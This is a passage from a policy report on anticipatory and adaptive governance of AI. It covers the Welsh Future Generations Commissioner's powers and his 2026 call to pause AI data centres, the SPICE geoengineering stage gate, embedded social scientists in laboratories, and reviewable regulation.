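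Walker told the Senedd committee that his power to conduct reviews was the strongest he had, but not a strong one, because public bodies do not have to carry out his recommendations. A review also can't suspend a decision while the commissioner looks into it, so a health board could sign a ten-year contract for diagnostic software hours after he opened one.

By March 2026 there had been only two reviews, both by Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Procuring well-being in Wales* (2021) examined how nine public bodies bought goods and services. Howe's office published its main research findings in May 2020 and the review's report nine months later, in February 2021. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review 2022* (2022) examined how the Welsh government was applying the Act. Both dealt with habits that public bodies had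 developed over several years, so neither shows how quickly the office could investigate a sudden change.

Money is one reason for the small number. Howe told the committee that reviews were expensive and that commissioners relied on ministers to pay for them. The office used to set money aside for planned reviews, but Walker said a change in accounting rules had ended this. As a result, a commissioner who wants to investigate the Welsh government may first have to ask it for the money. The committee called the situation unacceptable and wanted a solution before the Senedd dissolved in April 2026.

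The number of reviews also understates what the power can do. Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make public bodies act, and a threat takes much less time than an investigation. The threat works only while public bodies believe the commissioner can afford to carry it out. However, the Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee it was unclear whether even the completed reviews had changed anything.

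Israel's commissioner could intervene before a decision became final. His right to ask a parliamentary committee to wait worked almost like a veto because parliamentary time is limited. If a government needed to pass a bill before the session ended that week, and the commissioner asked for three weeks to study it, ministers might prefer to change the bill. A count of formal delays would therefore miss some of his influence, as it does in Wales.

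Researchers Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop told the Senedd committee that the Israeli commission's early abolition was an example of what can happen when a commissioner becomes too powerful. Cost was also a reason, and it is hard to tell from one case how much each reason mattered. Still, politicians who can abolish an office are unlikely to tolerate frequent delays for long, so a commissioner with the power to delay has good reason to use it sparingly.

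Hungary's commissioner could act to stop harm as well as report on it. The commissioner investigated complaints, could call on people damaging the environment to stop, and could seek to have an official decision suspended before it did serious damage. These powers suited environmental disputes, because an ombudsman who objects to a permit to fell a forest has a specific document to challenge and a deadline for doing so. They would be less useful against a change made through thousands of small decisions, such as schools gradually adopting an AI tutor.

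Hungary ended its separate office for future generations when it merged several specialised ombudsmen into one general office, so this case is weaker evidence than the Israeli one that powers of delay provoke politicians. The merger also added a step to investigations, because the deputy for future generations has to propose each one to the general ombudsman, who decides whether to open it.

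## What has the Welsh Commissioner done about AI, and when?

Derek Walker, the Welsh commissioner, made AI a priority in 2023, soon after ChatGPT brought it to wide attention, but his office then put more effort into food than into AI. Its AI work was mostly advising the Welsh government and bringing public bodies together. In November 2026 Walker became much more forceful and called for a pause on approving new AI data centres. He did this about two and a half years before his next scheduled report, and before developers had built most of their planned data centres. But campaigners had already asked for a pause, and ministers had intervened at one of the sites.

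### AI as an area of focus

In 2023, Walker named food and AI as areas of focus in his strategy, Cymru Can. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so he took up AI within 13 months. That is quick for a public body, although naming a subject in a strategy takes very little effort. The strategy covers seven years, as Walker wrote in his *Letter to Rebecca Evans MS* (2026), and he planned to review it about halfway through. The office's first formal chance to reconsider its priorities would come about three years after he set them.

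By 2025, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales was giving food more prominence than AI. The Commissioner presented the 2025 report's 50 recommendations under climate and nature, health and well-being, culture and the Welsh language, food, and a well-being economy, with no heading for AI. The Commissioner's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) also had a chapter called "A Focus on Food" but none on AI.

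The office explained the difference on 9 February 2026, at a hearing of the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026). Heledd Morgan, its director of implementation and impact, said the office had limited capacity and had found "real energy and willingness in the system" to work on food. Other organisations were already doing quite a lot on AI, so her colleagues mainly brought together people who might not otherwise have met.

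The office had given 825 pieces of advice and support in the first three quarters of the year, compared with 540 in the whole of the previous year. Eight more public bodies had also come under the Act, but the office had received no extra money to help them.

Working with willing public bodies is a sensible way to use a small staff. Within ten months of the 2025 report, three public bodies had committed to local food strategies. But this approach favours problems that people already recognise. Health board members know what bad food does to patients, but in 2023 few could say what AI would do to their hospital. If a commissioner waits until public bodies are as willing to act on a new technology, it may already be entrenched.

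Morgan described one definite result. The commissioner's office had recommended that the Welsh government set up a dedicated resource for AI, and the government had since created an Office for Artificial Intelligence. The commissioner's staff had worked on this with the Centre for Digital Public Services, which was about to join the new Office. The staff also sat on a group of public-sector leaders that advised on AI, and were trying to shape the new Office's forthcoming guidance. Walker had helped with an online course on AI for public servants.

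In her answer, Morgan gave no date for the recommendation or the new Office, so it is hard to tell how quickly the government responded. Ministers were already working on AI and might have created the Office anyway. Still, it was a good recommendation for a slow-moving institution to make, because a permanent team inside government can follow AI from month to month, which is hard for a commissioner whose main report comes out every four years.

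In July 2026, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) gave AI more attention. It listed AI beside food as a "critical focus" and included a three-page chapter on it, compared with five pages for food.

### Data centres in Wales

By then, developers were planning data centres far larger than most of those already in Wales. *Data centres in Wales* (Woodgate, 2026), a briefing for the Senedd, cites a UK government estimate that Wales had 154 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024, more than anywhere else in Great Britain outside London. A shorter Senedd Research article with the same title (2026) lists five developments of 148, 150, 200, 349 and about 600 megawatts. Part of the 148-megawatt campus in Cardiff already exists. The other four total about 1,300 megawatts, more than eight times Wales's 2024 capacity.

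In November 2025 the UK government encouraged this growth by announcing a second Welsh "AI growth zone", an area where it aims to speed up planning approval and access to electricity. Barry (2025) reported in the Western Mail that the zone, in south Wales, would include Microsoft's project in Newport and a campus of ten data centres on the site of the old Ford engine plant in Bridgend.

Members of the Senedd had already been asking about the environmental effects. In April 2025, a few weeks before Walker's report, one asked how the Welsh government would meet data centres' growing demand for energy. The minister replied that officials were working with data-centre and network operators, and that electricity demand in Wales would probably rise by 300 per cent by 2050 (Senedd, 2025). In January 2026 another member asked about AI data centres' water use. The minister answered that a new advisory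 group would help the government understand AI's environmental impacts (Senedd, *WQ98006*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Morgan described her office's work on AI and said that Wales should consider AI's environmental impact, but she did not mention data centres.

Woodgate also identified a gap in Welsh planning policy. Unlike English and Scottish policy, it did not mention data centres, so councils did not have to give any specific weight to the need for them.

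### The call for a pause

Others had begun to demand restrictions by the summer of 2026. In August Zack Polanski, the Green Party leader, urged the UK government to "slam the brakes" on new data centres because of the risk of water shortages (Thompson, 2026, *‘Slam the brakes’ on new data centres or risk water shortages*). By late October Friends of the Earth was collecting signatures for a Welsh moratorium. Its petition, *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales* (2026), asked for a plan showing how many data centres Wales could support while meeting its climate and nature targets.

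The Welsh government intervened at one site, a hospital park-and-ride in Cardiff where a developer wanted to build a data centre. *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene* (Molloy, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers had issued a holding direction, which temporarily prevented the council from approving the scheme. In November they "called in" the application to decide it themselves. *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* (Shipton, 2026) reported that they did so less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet.

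Walker published *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price, 2026) on 20 November, eight days after Shipton's report. According to Price, he wanted the pause to last until national guidance and safeguards were in place, and he wanted decisions on data centres to comply with the Well-being of Future Generations Act.

On 4 December the countryside charity CPRW backed him. *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (Shipton, 2026) described the aim as a pause until the data centres' collective environmental impact could be fully assessed.

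Collective impact is a good reason to act early. Suppose a river can spare ten million litres of water a day, and five data centres in different council areas each need three million. Each council examines its own application, finds that the river has enough water and approves it. Together they need fifteen million litres, but nobody is responsible for adding up the figures. If the shortage becomes obvious only when the fourth data centre opens, the first three will already be running. National guidance could require somebody to calculate the total demand before the first council decides.

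The proposal had influential opponents even before Walker made it. In September the Labour politician Andy Burnham told a Labour MP that he "won't go as far as a moratorium" (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). He understood the concerns but argued that data centres could attract investment. In Cardiff, the local MP and former Welsh Secretary Jo Stevens supported the park-and-ride scheme, and is thought to be the first elected politician to have done so (Shipton, 2026, *MP urged to reconsider her backing for controversial data centre*). The UK government has said the two growth zones could support around 3,400 jobs in north Wales and at least 5,000 in the south. Senedd Research notes that these include temporary jobs and that data centres need few permanent staff.

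The Welsh government that took office in May 2026 had shown more interest in shaping the industry than in stopping it. Adam Price, the minister responsible for enterprise and energy, said "we don't just want to host hard infrastructure" and wanted Wales to benefit from it. The ministers' decision to call in one application fits that view, because they can still approve it. Walker cannot force them to go further, and campaigners were still asking for the pause two weeks after his statement.

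| Date | AI and data centres | The commissioner's office |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 2023 | | Makes AI an area of focus, beside food |
| Spring 2025 | A Senedd member asks about data centres' energy demand | Makes 50 recommendations, with a heading for food but not AI |
| November 2025 | UK government announces a second Welsh AI growth zone | |
| February 2026 | Wales has an Office for Artificial Intelligence | Describes its own role as mainly bringing people together |
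| July 2026 | Four large planned schemes total about 1,300 megawatts | Gives AI a chapter in its annual report |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scores about 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4; ministers put the Cardiff scheme on hold | |
| November 2026 | Ministers call in the Cardiff scheme | Calls for a pause on approving AI data centres |

### Was this early or late?

On a favourable reading, Walker acted early even though his timetable makes that difficult. Instead of waiting for his 2029 report, he made a public statement, which is quicker and cheaper than a formal review, while most of the proposed capacity was still only planned. Data centres fit most of Collingridge's indicators of inflexibility, so the time to question one is before construction. A council can refuse an application fairly cheaply, but it usually has to compensate the developer if it later withdraws permission.

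However, Walker's call came late. The Bridgend campus of about 600 megawatts had planning approval by July 2026, according to Woodgate, and a pause on new approvals would not affect it. The campus accounts for about 46 per cent of the 1,300 megawatts, so at least that share had been approved before Walker spoke. His call came about a year after the second growth zone was announced and eleven weeks after ministers first stepped in at Cardiff. It also narrowly missed the deadline, earlier that month, for the new government's well-being objectives, which would have been easier to influence while ministers were still drafting them.

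The less favourable reading is that Walker acted forcefully on AI only when it began to resemble problems his office already understood. His staff had long worked on rivers, energy and the electricity grid, all of which AI data centres affect. For almost three years before the call, they had dealt with AI by advising, convening and helping with guidance. Walker could have asked public bodies to pause other uses of AI, such as chatbots that answer questions about benefits, but he made his most forceful demand about data centres.

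This reading explains the timing better, but the office had done some work on AI before the data centres became a major public dispute. It had named AI as a priority in 2023 and had already recommended the dedicated government resource. There were also practical reasons to begin with data centres. The Welsh government controls planning policy, so it can grant a pause on data centres, but it could hardly stop an American company from releasing a model. A planning application also gives objectors a specific decision to challenge, as environmental permits did for Hungary's commissioner.

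Data centres are an unusually easy case of the dilemma of control. A developer can estimate a building's electricity and water use before construction starts, so the information problem is fairly mild. Nobody can estimate in the same way how an AI tutor will affect children's reading over ten years, and no planning committee votes on whether pupils may use it. A pause on Welsh data centres would not slow changes like that, because a school in Swansea can use a model that runs in Ireland.

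One call by one commissioner is not enough evidence to tell whether the office would act as promptly on a harm like that. If it did not, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was its environmental background, its small staff or the fact that there was no decision to object to. A larger budget would help only if staffing was the obstacle. The Welsh record is also weak evidence about commissioners elsewhere, whose powers have been different.

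## What does anticipatory governance propose, and has it worked?

Supporters of anticipatory governance want people to influence a technology while researchers are still deciding what to work on. A planning authority, by contrast, can object to a data centre only after somebody has applied to build one. Anticipatory methods have changed what some publicly funded laboratories do, and one British funder delayed an experiment for so long that its leader cancelled it. But nobody has shown that these methods changed the course of a whole technology, and hardly anyone has tried them inside the companies that build AI.

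### Assessment alongside research

The approach grew out of dissatisfaction with technology assessment, the practice of advising politicians about a technology's likely effects. The US Congress had an office for this from 1974 until abolishing it in 1995. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, complained that such offices usually needed a political trigger before they started work and had little contact with researchers, so society could only decide how to cope with what scientists had already proposed.

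Dutch researchers had already tried to fix this in the 1980s and 1990s by developing constructive technology assessment, which feeds the results of an assessment back into the design. Its practitioners identify who is developing a technology and who has a stake in it, run small controlled experiments to reveal unexpected effects, and arrange discussions between innovators and the public. Johan Schot and Arie Rip, who helped develop the method, wanted social aspects to become "additional design criteria" before the technology was deeply embedded. For example, a company designing a water meter would treat a tenant's wish to keep her bathing hours private as a requirement, just like battery life.

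Guston and Sarewitz wanted to go further and place social scientists in the research process from the start. Their version has four activities, which go on at the same time:

- studying how people responded to similar technologies in the past
- mapping which laboratories are doing what, from publications, patents and interviews
- tracking what the public knows, hopes and fears
- bringing scientists and lay people together to discuss possible effects

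One of their examples was a proposal to clean polluted air by scattering tiny crystals whose pores would capture particular chemicals. People might welcome cleaner air but object to breathing in the crystals. If a survey revealed this while the crystals existed only in a laboratory, the chemists could try securing them inside a filter. If the survey came after a company had built a factory to make the spray, the company would have a reason to dispute the findings.

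### Several futures instead of one

In the same article, Guston and Sarewitz wrote that technological development is largely unpredictable "and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". By 2010 the phrase had changed its meaning, and Guston had made anticipatory governance the central aim of a research centre. In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) says he does not use "anticipate" as a synonym for "predict". He traces the word to the Latin for taking something in beforehand and connects it with capacity. A society with this capacity can manage a new technology "while such management is still possible".

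Guston and Sarewitz compared the problem to hurricanes. Nobody can say years ahead which town a hurricane will hit, but building codes and evacuation plans reduce the damage wherever it lands. Similarly, people can discuss several plausible futures for a technology and prepare for all of them. *Foresight Study on the Risk Governance of New Technologies* (Read, Kass and colleagues, 2014) used this approach, developing four scenarios for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules.

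Suppose a city is building a bus depot, and a forecaster says that driverless buses will probably arrive before it opens. If the council plans only for that future, it will spend £20 million on a depot without staff rooms, and another £9 million adding them if the forecast is wrong. But suppose the council also discusses a future in which driverless buses keep failing their safety tests, and an architect suggests including an empty wing. The wing would add £1 million to the price and cost another £1 million to turn into staff rooms. If the drivers stay, the depot will cost £22 million instead of £29 million.

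The wing is worth building if the chance that the drivers stay is above one in eight. The council therefore still needs a rough estimate of that chance, but it can make the right choice even if the estimate is badly wrong. By considering a second future, the council can also see where flexibility would be useful, which it couldn't learn from the advice to "keep your options open".

Someone must still decide which futures are worth discussing. Guston's centre found that researchers often judged scenarios by their plausibility without a clear idea of what plausibility meant, and in 2009 it held an international workshop on the question.

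### What the Arizona centre produced

Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, divided the approach into foresight, public engagement and the integration of social and natural scientists. They argued that these must be built together because each depends on the others. For example, people at a public meeting need scenarios to discuss a technology that doesn't exist yet, and social scientists in a laboratory need to know what the public thinks.

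The main test of the idea was the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which Guston directed. A 2003 American law had required the national nanotechnology programme to consider social concerns and seek regular public input. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American research, first planned to spend about $13 million on a single centre. It then split the money between two, giving Arizona $6.2 million and a Californian centre $5 million for 2005 to 2010. Together they received about $2.2 million a year, just over 0.5 per cent of what the US government had spent on nanotechnology in 2001.

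For foresight, the centre wrote short scenes from possible futures, asked scientists to remove technical mistakes, and distributed them for discussion. It also held three scenario workshops, including one with a laboratory developing a table-top device to detect signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva before the patient had symptoms. The laboratory's researchers changed the focus of their work afterwards.

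The centre's largest exercise in public engagement was a citizens' forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement, held in six places across the United States in spring 2008. Guston concludes that ordinary people can make discerning judgements about an emerging technology. The centre also ran monthly science cafés, which drew 40 to 50 people, and sent doctoral students into laboratories as part of its work on integration. Two of its researchers combined foresight, engagement and integration in Phoenix, where they developed scenarios with the city's planners, held neighbourhood discussions and brought nanotechnology into the debate on the city's long-term plan.

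Most of these results are activities or opinions. The changed focus of the diagnostic device is a more definite effect, but the source for it is the centre's own director. The effect on nanotechnology as a whole is even harder to judge. Nerlich (2018) recalls that academics expected a public outcry that never came, "despite of (or because of)" all the early engagement. Engagement may have calmed people, or they may never have been very interested in nanoparticles. No comparable country developed the technology without such a programme, so the history doesn't show which explanation is right.

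### The balloon that never flew

The British researchers Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten developed a related framework while working on an actual dispute. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013) describes its four dimensions. Anticipation means asking "what if?" about a project's possible consequences. Reflexivity means researchers examine their own assumptions and motives. Inclusion means bringing other people into the discussion early. Responsiveness means being able and willing to change course based on what this process reveals, and the other three accomplish little without it.

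The dispute was about SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Scientists and engineers from four British universities were studying whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, they wanted to find suitable particles, model the effects of releasing them and test a way of delivering them. For the test, they planned to raise a hose to a height of one kilometre with a tethered balloon and pump water through it. Matthew Watson, the project's leader, described this as a one-twentieth scale model.

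The test itself was almost harmless, since the balloon would have sprayed only water. The worry was about what it might lead to. A successful test could make geoengineering look like an easy alternative to cutting emissions, and once institutions had invested in the equipment they would have an interest in using it. The research councils, which were paying for the project, therefore set up a stage gate, a point at which work must stop until somebody approves the next step. Fondazione Bassetti (2013) explains that an independent panel would assess the team's answers and advise the councils on whether the test should proceed, and on what conditions. The team had to satisfy five criteria:

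- It had identified the risks, could manage them, and they were acceptable.
- The test complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
- It had described possible applications and impacts, and had arranged to review them.
- It had ways of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

Ordinary safety reviews cover the first two criteria, safety and regulation, but the other three concern a technology that might not exist for decades. When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied on the first two but wanted more work on the rest.

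That September the team announced the test at the British Science Festival. Cambridge University Department of Engineering said in *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival* that the test would probably take place within a few months. Later that month the research councils postponed it so that the team could do more to consult people outside the project.

Watson cancelled the balloon test in May 2012 for two reasons. The first was that no rules existed for such experiments, so even a harmless demonstration felt "somewhat premature", he said in a report carried by elEconomista. The second was a patent application for the delivery system, which two people involved in the project had filed before the team proposed SPICE. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012) quotes Watson as saying that the team learned the details only a year into the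 project and that many members, including him, felt "significant discomfort". Peter Davidson, one of the applicants, insisted that he had told the main funder, before it approved the project, that he might have intellectual property.

None of the five criteria directly covered who owned the invention, so the panel did not foresee the patent dispute that helped to end the test. The gate was useful because the dispute came to light during the delay it caused. Without that delay, the balloon might have flown in the autumn of 2011, before most of the team had discussed the patent. This supports Collingridge's preference for being able to correct mistakes over trying to predict them.

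Stopping also caused little disruption. The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate change project* reports that almost all the rest of the research carried on as normal, though Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, regretted losing the field trial. Like the biologists before Asilomar, the SPICE team depended on public money and had no product to sell. Stilgoe and his co-authors had worked alongside the project, so they weren't independent judges of its success.

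A similar balloon test was cancelled nine years later. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that a committee set up by Harvard University wanted public discussion in Sweden, including about the consequences for the indigenous Sami people, before researchers did any of their planned work there. The two cancellations show that outsiders can stop a geoengineering experiment early. It is unclear whether they were right to stop these tests, which might have shown that the technology was impractical.

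### Social scientists in the laboratory

The best numerical evidence comes from Erik Fisher, a co-author of the 2008 chapter. Fisher spent 33 months in a laboratory developing a way for social scientists to take part in research, then tested a shorter version elsewhere in the Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) project. In the standard design, a doctoral student joins a laboratory for 12 weeks and regularly asks its researchers a set of questions about a decision they are making, including what they are trying to do, what else they could do and whom it might affect. The researchers can ignore anything that comes up.

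Fisher calls the intended effect midstream modulation because it happens after research receives funding and before a product goes on sale. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, which applied the method to four early-career researchers in Germany, describes how a change can develop. At first, social factors influence the work without anyone noticing. Then a researcher becomes aware of them, and finally she may change something on purpose. For example, a chemist might realise that she uses a toxic solvent only because her supervisor did, and try a safer one.

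Many researchers at first denied that they had any choices to make. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes a laboratory director who told a visiting student, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, a participant in that study exclaimed after an exercise, "I guess this really is a decision!"

The project eventually included 30 studies in 13 countries, in fields such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience. According to Fisher's report to the NSF, available on the grants database Grantome, researchers came to see their work differently in 93 per cent of the studies. They discussed values more in 83 per cent, and changed their procedures or the direction of their research in 66 per cent (20 of the 30). The results differed sharply depending on how closely the students chose to follow the set questions.

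| How often the student used the questions | Studies | Studies in which researchers changed their practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequently | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequently | 11 | 9 |
| Not in this way | 8 | 0 |

This pattern is striking, but it doesn't prove that the questions caused the changes, because Fisher did not randomly assign students to use them. Friendly researchers would be more likely both to sit through the questions and to try something new. The students also recorded the effects of their own visits.

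It is also hard to decide what counts as an improvement. In one laboratory the discussions shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours, and in another they led to a new approach to an experiment that had failed. These changes give scientists a reason to welcome a visitor, but they mostly make research more efficient and may have little to do with its effects on society. Fisher's figure of 66 per cent includes changes of every kind.

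*The implementation of embedded researchers in policy, public services, and commercial settings*, a systematic map of research on such placements in general, concludes that it is still unclear what effects they have and how long those effects last. STIR is good evidence that scientists will reconsider their choices if someone asks about them regularly, but it doesn't show whether the resulting technologies did less harm.

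### Experiments on technologies that do not exist yet

Some recent proposals apply these ideas to AI. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) suggest running controlled experiments that put present-day people into different versions of a possible future. Researchers already use scenarios to imagine how people might behave, and these experiments would measure what they do.

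Suppose an app will soon be able to detect lies in phone calls. An experimenter could give half the participants a mock version and the other half an ordinary phone, then count how often each group accuses a caller of lying. Experimenters can also simulate the technology with written descriptions, virtual reality or a hidden person playing the machine. In one set of studies, people took orders from a robot boss that blinked automatically while an experimenter watching by camera made its decisions.

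Their main example is their own work on driverless cars. From 2016 they asked people what a car should do if it could not avoid killing someone. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but they wanted to buy cars that protected the passengers. A government could learn from this that buyers might avoid cars that were required to save the most lives. A later online version, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. By 2024, about eight years after the first experiments, Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco.

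Rahwan and his colleagues say this research influenced policy recommendations and later laws. They admit that such influence is hard to assess, because technology companies and sometimes policymakers do not disclose how they use behavioural research.

The method can go wrong if participants misjudge how they would feel in an unfamiliar world, if the real technology differs from the mock version, or if society changes before the technology arrives. For instance, the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. To limit these problems, Rahwan and his colleagues recommend studying technologies that have at least reached a small working prototype and whose effects would be moderate and appear soon after release.

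These restrictions are sensible but exclude much of what is worrying about AI. The researchers suggest dividing AI into narrower applications, such as a system that decides which patients a hospital should treat first. An afternoon's experiment can show whether nurses overrule such a system, but not whether hospitals will still have nurses who know how to overrule it after twenty years of use. This method is least able to measure effects that develop over a generation, which matter most to an institution for future generations.

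Waiting for a prototype also leaves less warning. Experimental cars took years to become a taxi service, but a developer can add a new ability to a chatbot through a software update. If the experiment takes six months and the update comes after three, the experimenters will end up studying a technology that has already been released.

Other proposals are further from being tested. In *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology*, Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025) imagine software that would show policymakers the possible risks from quantum computing and update the probability of each as evidence arrived. They think the idea could be transferred to AI. The software is only a concept so far, and someone would have to supply the initial probabilities, which people lack when a technology is really new.

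*The Sentience Readiness Index* applies the idea of building capacity to sentient AI by scoring 31 jurisdictions out of 100 on their readiness for it, using a language model's ratings and expert review. Britain came first with 49, partly because a 2022 law on animal sentience had created a permanent committee to examine government policy. Research was the strongest category in every jurisdiction, and the readiness of the professions was the weakest. A government can use the index to see what it lacks, but no country has yet had to deal with a sentient AI, so nobody knows whether a higher score would help.

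### The danger of too much imagination

In 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised work on imagined technologies as "speculative ethics". He noticed that writers often introduce a technology as a possibility and then treat it as if it were coming. For example, a writer might say that if implants could read thoughts, employers might misuse them, and a page later discuss how to protect workers from thought-reading employers. Nordmann thought this wasted scarce ethical attention on problems that might never arise. He has also argued that people can respond well to developments they never imagined if their institutions adapt and learn quickly.

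The history of nanotechnology gives his view some support. Rahwan and his colleagues recall that surveys about twenty years ago asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds. They concede that the question now has little value because the technology developed differently. The Arizona centre chose human enhancement for its citizens' forum. When the centre received less money than it requested, it kept human enhancement as a research theme and dropped environmental health and safety, although most nanotechnology products then on sale were fairly ordinary.

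In an editorial for *Science & Technology Studies*, Aykut warns that expert knowledge about the future can narrow people's sense of what is possible. For example, a council that has discussed four scenarios may treat them as the only possibilities.

Discussing several futures partly answers Nordmann, because it is harder to mistake a scenario for a fact when the next one contradicts it. Rahwan's rule about prototypes also excludes the wilder possibilities. But researchers who stay closer to existing technology can give less warning, even if they waste less time on fantasies.

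AI changes this balance somewhat, because speculation about AI has a better record. About a decade ago, researchers tested whether people would cooperate with software agents that pursued their own interests. People were less willing to cooperate with a benevolent machine than with a person, because they thought it was acceptable to exploit a machine. Rahwan and his colleagues say such studies might have seemed highly speculative only a few years before chatbots and AI agents spread.

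### Who has to listen?

Another criticism is that public engagement does not change who holds power. Participants in the 2008 forum could not redirect a grant or stop an experiment. The scientists in Fisher's studies decided for themselves whether to change anything. This probably made them more willing to take part, but it also meant they could carry on as before without being accountable to anyone.

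American law did little to help anticipatory governance. Fisher and Mahajan argue in *Contradictory intent* that the 2003 nanotechnology law required officials both to get the technology into use rapidly and to pay more attention to its effects on society, without resolving the tension between these aims. Officials who have to choose between them will find new products easier to count than avoided harms.

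Guston has answered such critics modestly. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) considers the charge that the approach makes social scientists complicit in the arrogance of the technologies they study. He concludes that it may not be a complete solution, but it gives some influence to people whom earlier debates left out. This is a reasonable defence of holding citizens' forums, but in making it he gives up the claim that they are enough to control a technology.

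SPICE was different because the research councils could block the test. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has also moved towards giving governments a larger role. Its 2024 framework for the anticipatory governance of emerging technologies has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. Strategic intelligence includes foresight and technology assessment, so the first three elements largely cover what the Arizona centre did. The last two add international agreements and rules that governments can adjust. The framework is advisory, and governments have had little time to show whether following it makes them act earlier.

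### Private companies at speed

These methods are harder to use in AI companies than in publicly funded laboratories, and the first problem is access. A university scientist may accept a visitor because her funder encourages it and she expects to publish her results anyway, but a company has secrets to protect. At a workshop described in CNS-ASU's *Nanotechnology, Business, and Anticipatory Governance*, participants noted that small companies sometimes "go dark" for a period or don't apply for patents, so people mapping the field lose track of them. Rahwan and his colleagues warn that technology companies may increasingly do the behavioural research on future products themselves and have few incentives to publish it.

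Speed is another problem. Guston and Sarewitz thought their approach might take several decades to gain broad acceptance, as energy efficiency and pollution prevention had. The SPICE test was cancelled about eleven months after the panel met. OpenAI had a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of shelving it, so a panel working at the British pace would have been judging a model that had already been replaced.

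Fisher's method might cope with this better than a panel. A visitor who spends 12 weeks with the people training a model could influence how they make decisions, and they would take any new habits to the next model. Some laboratories saved time by using the method, which might persuade a company to try it. But a company can easily welcome the questions that speed up its work and ignore those that would delay a release. No researcher has yet shown that scientists under strong commercial pressure would respond as Fisher's did.

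A public body could still use a stage gate when a company needs something from it. A health ministry could ask the five SPICE questions before buying an AI system for its hospitals, and refuse to sign until it had good answers. A research council could do the same before giving a developer access to publicly owned computers. But if a company trains a model with its own money and sells it directly to the public, no public body is funding or buying the model, so a government would need a law to impose a stage gate.

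## Can AI rules be written to change as evidence arrives?

Legislators can write rules that change as evidence arrives, and the European Union's AI Act contains several. Getting officials to carry out the promised reviews and act on them is harder. American agencies have often promised to re-examine old rules and left no sign that they did. The EU's first yearly review of the AI Act used incident data that were almost a year old and identified only one gap, which lawmakers had already agreed to close.

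Adaptive regulation means writing rules that provide for their own review and change. A government accepts that it knows too little when it first acts, so it makes a provisional rule and plans to correct it. This applies Collingridge's advice about corrigible technologies to rules.

### Do agencies keep their promises to review?

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for American programmes that practised what they called planned adaptation. A programme qualified if the government committed in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and made a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review.

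McCray and colleagues collected 32 federal initiatives, mostly on the environment, health and safety, and found that only five met both conditions. Six of the others were policy statements promising reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept such a promise. Some agencies had changed rules without gathering new evidence. The road-safety agency had published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule. The search was informal and may have missed some reviews. But lawyers and officials had suggested many of the cases as promising examples, so five in 32 may well overstate how common planned adaptation was.

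Air pollution regulation was the most developed of the five. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. The EPA fell behind schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued. Even so, the reviews changed many limits, tightening some and relaxing others. The EPA at first measured all airborne particles. When studies linked the worst health effects to small particles, it switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later set a limit for those under 2.5.

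Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform these reviews. McCray and his co-authors argue that people have little reason to fund research on a decision they regard as permanent, so a review date eases the information problem by creating demand for evidence. A review date might have led to independent studies of leaded petrol decades earlier.

In aviation, events rather than set dates prompt safety reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. It has issued more than 10,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport, and the authorities have carried out over 80 per cent of them. Congress made the board independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's advice.

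In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. Outsiders such as Congress had usually imposed planned adaptation where it existed. Agencies had understandable reasons to resist it, including small budgets and the difficulty of enforcing a rule that everyone expects to change.

### Five ways to build change into a rule

| Instrument | What sets it off | Which half of the dilemma it eases | How it can fail |
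|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A date | Information: researchers have a deadline to work towards | Officials miss the date or ignore the findings |
| Sunset clause | A date on which the rule expires | Power: a bad rule is less likely to become entrenched | A good rule lapses, or lawmakers renew a bad one out of habit |
| Regulatory sandbox | A company's application to join | Information: a small trial reveals faults before wide use | Some harms appear only at scale, and risky companies stay away |
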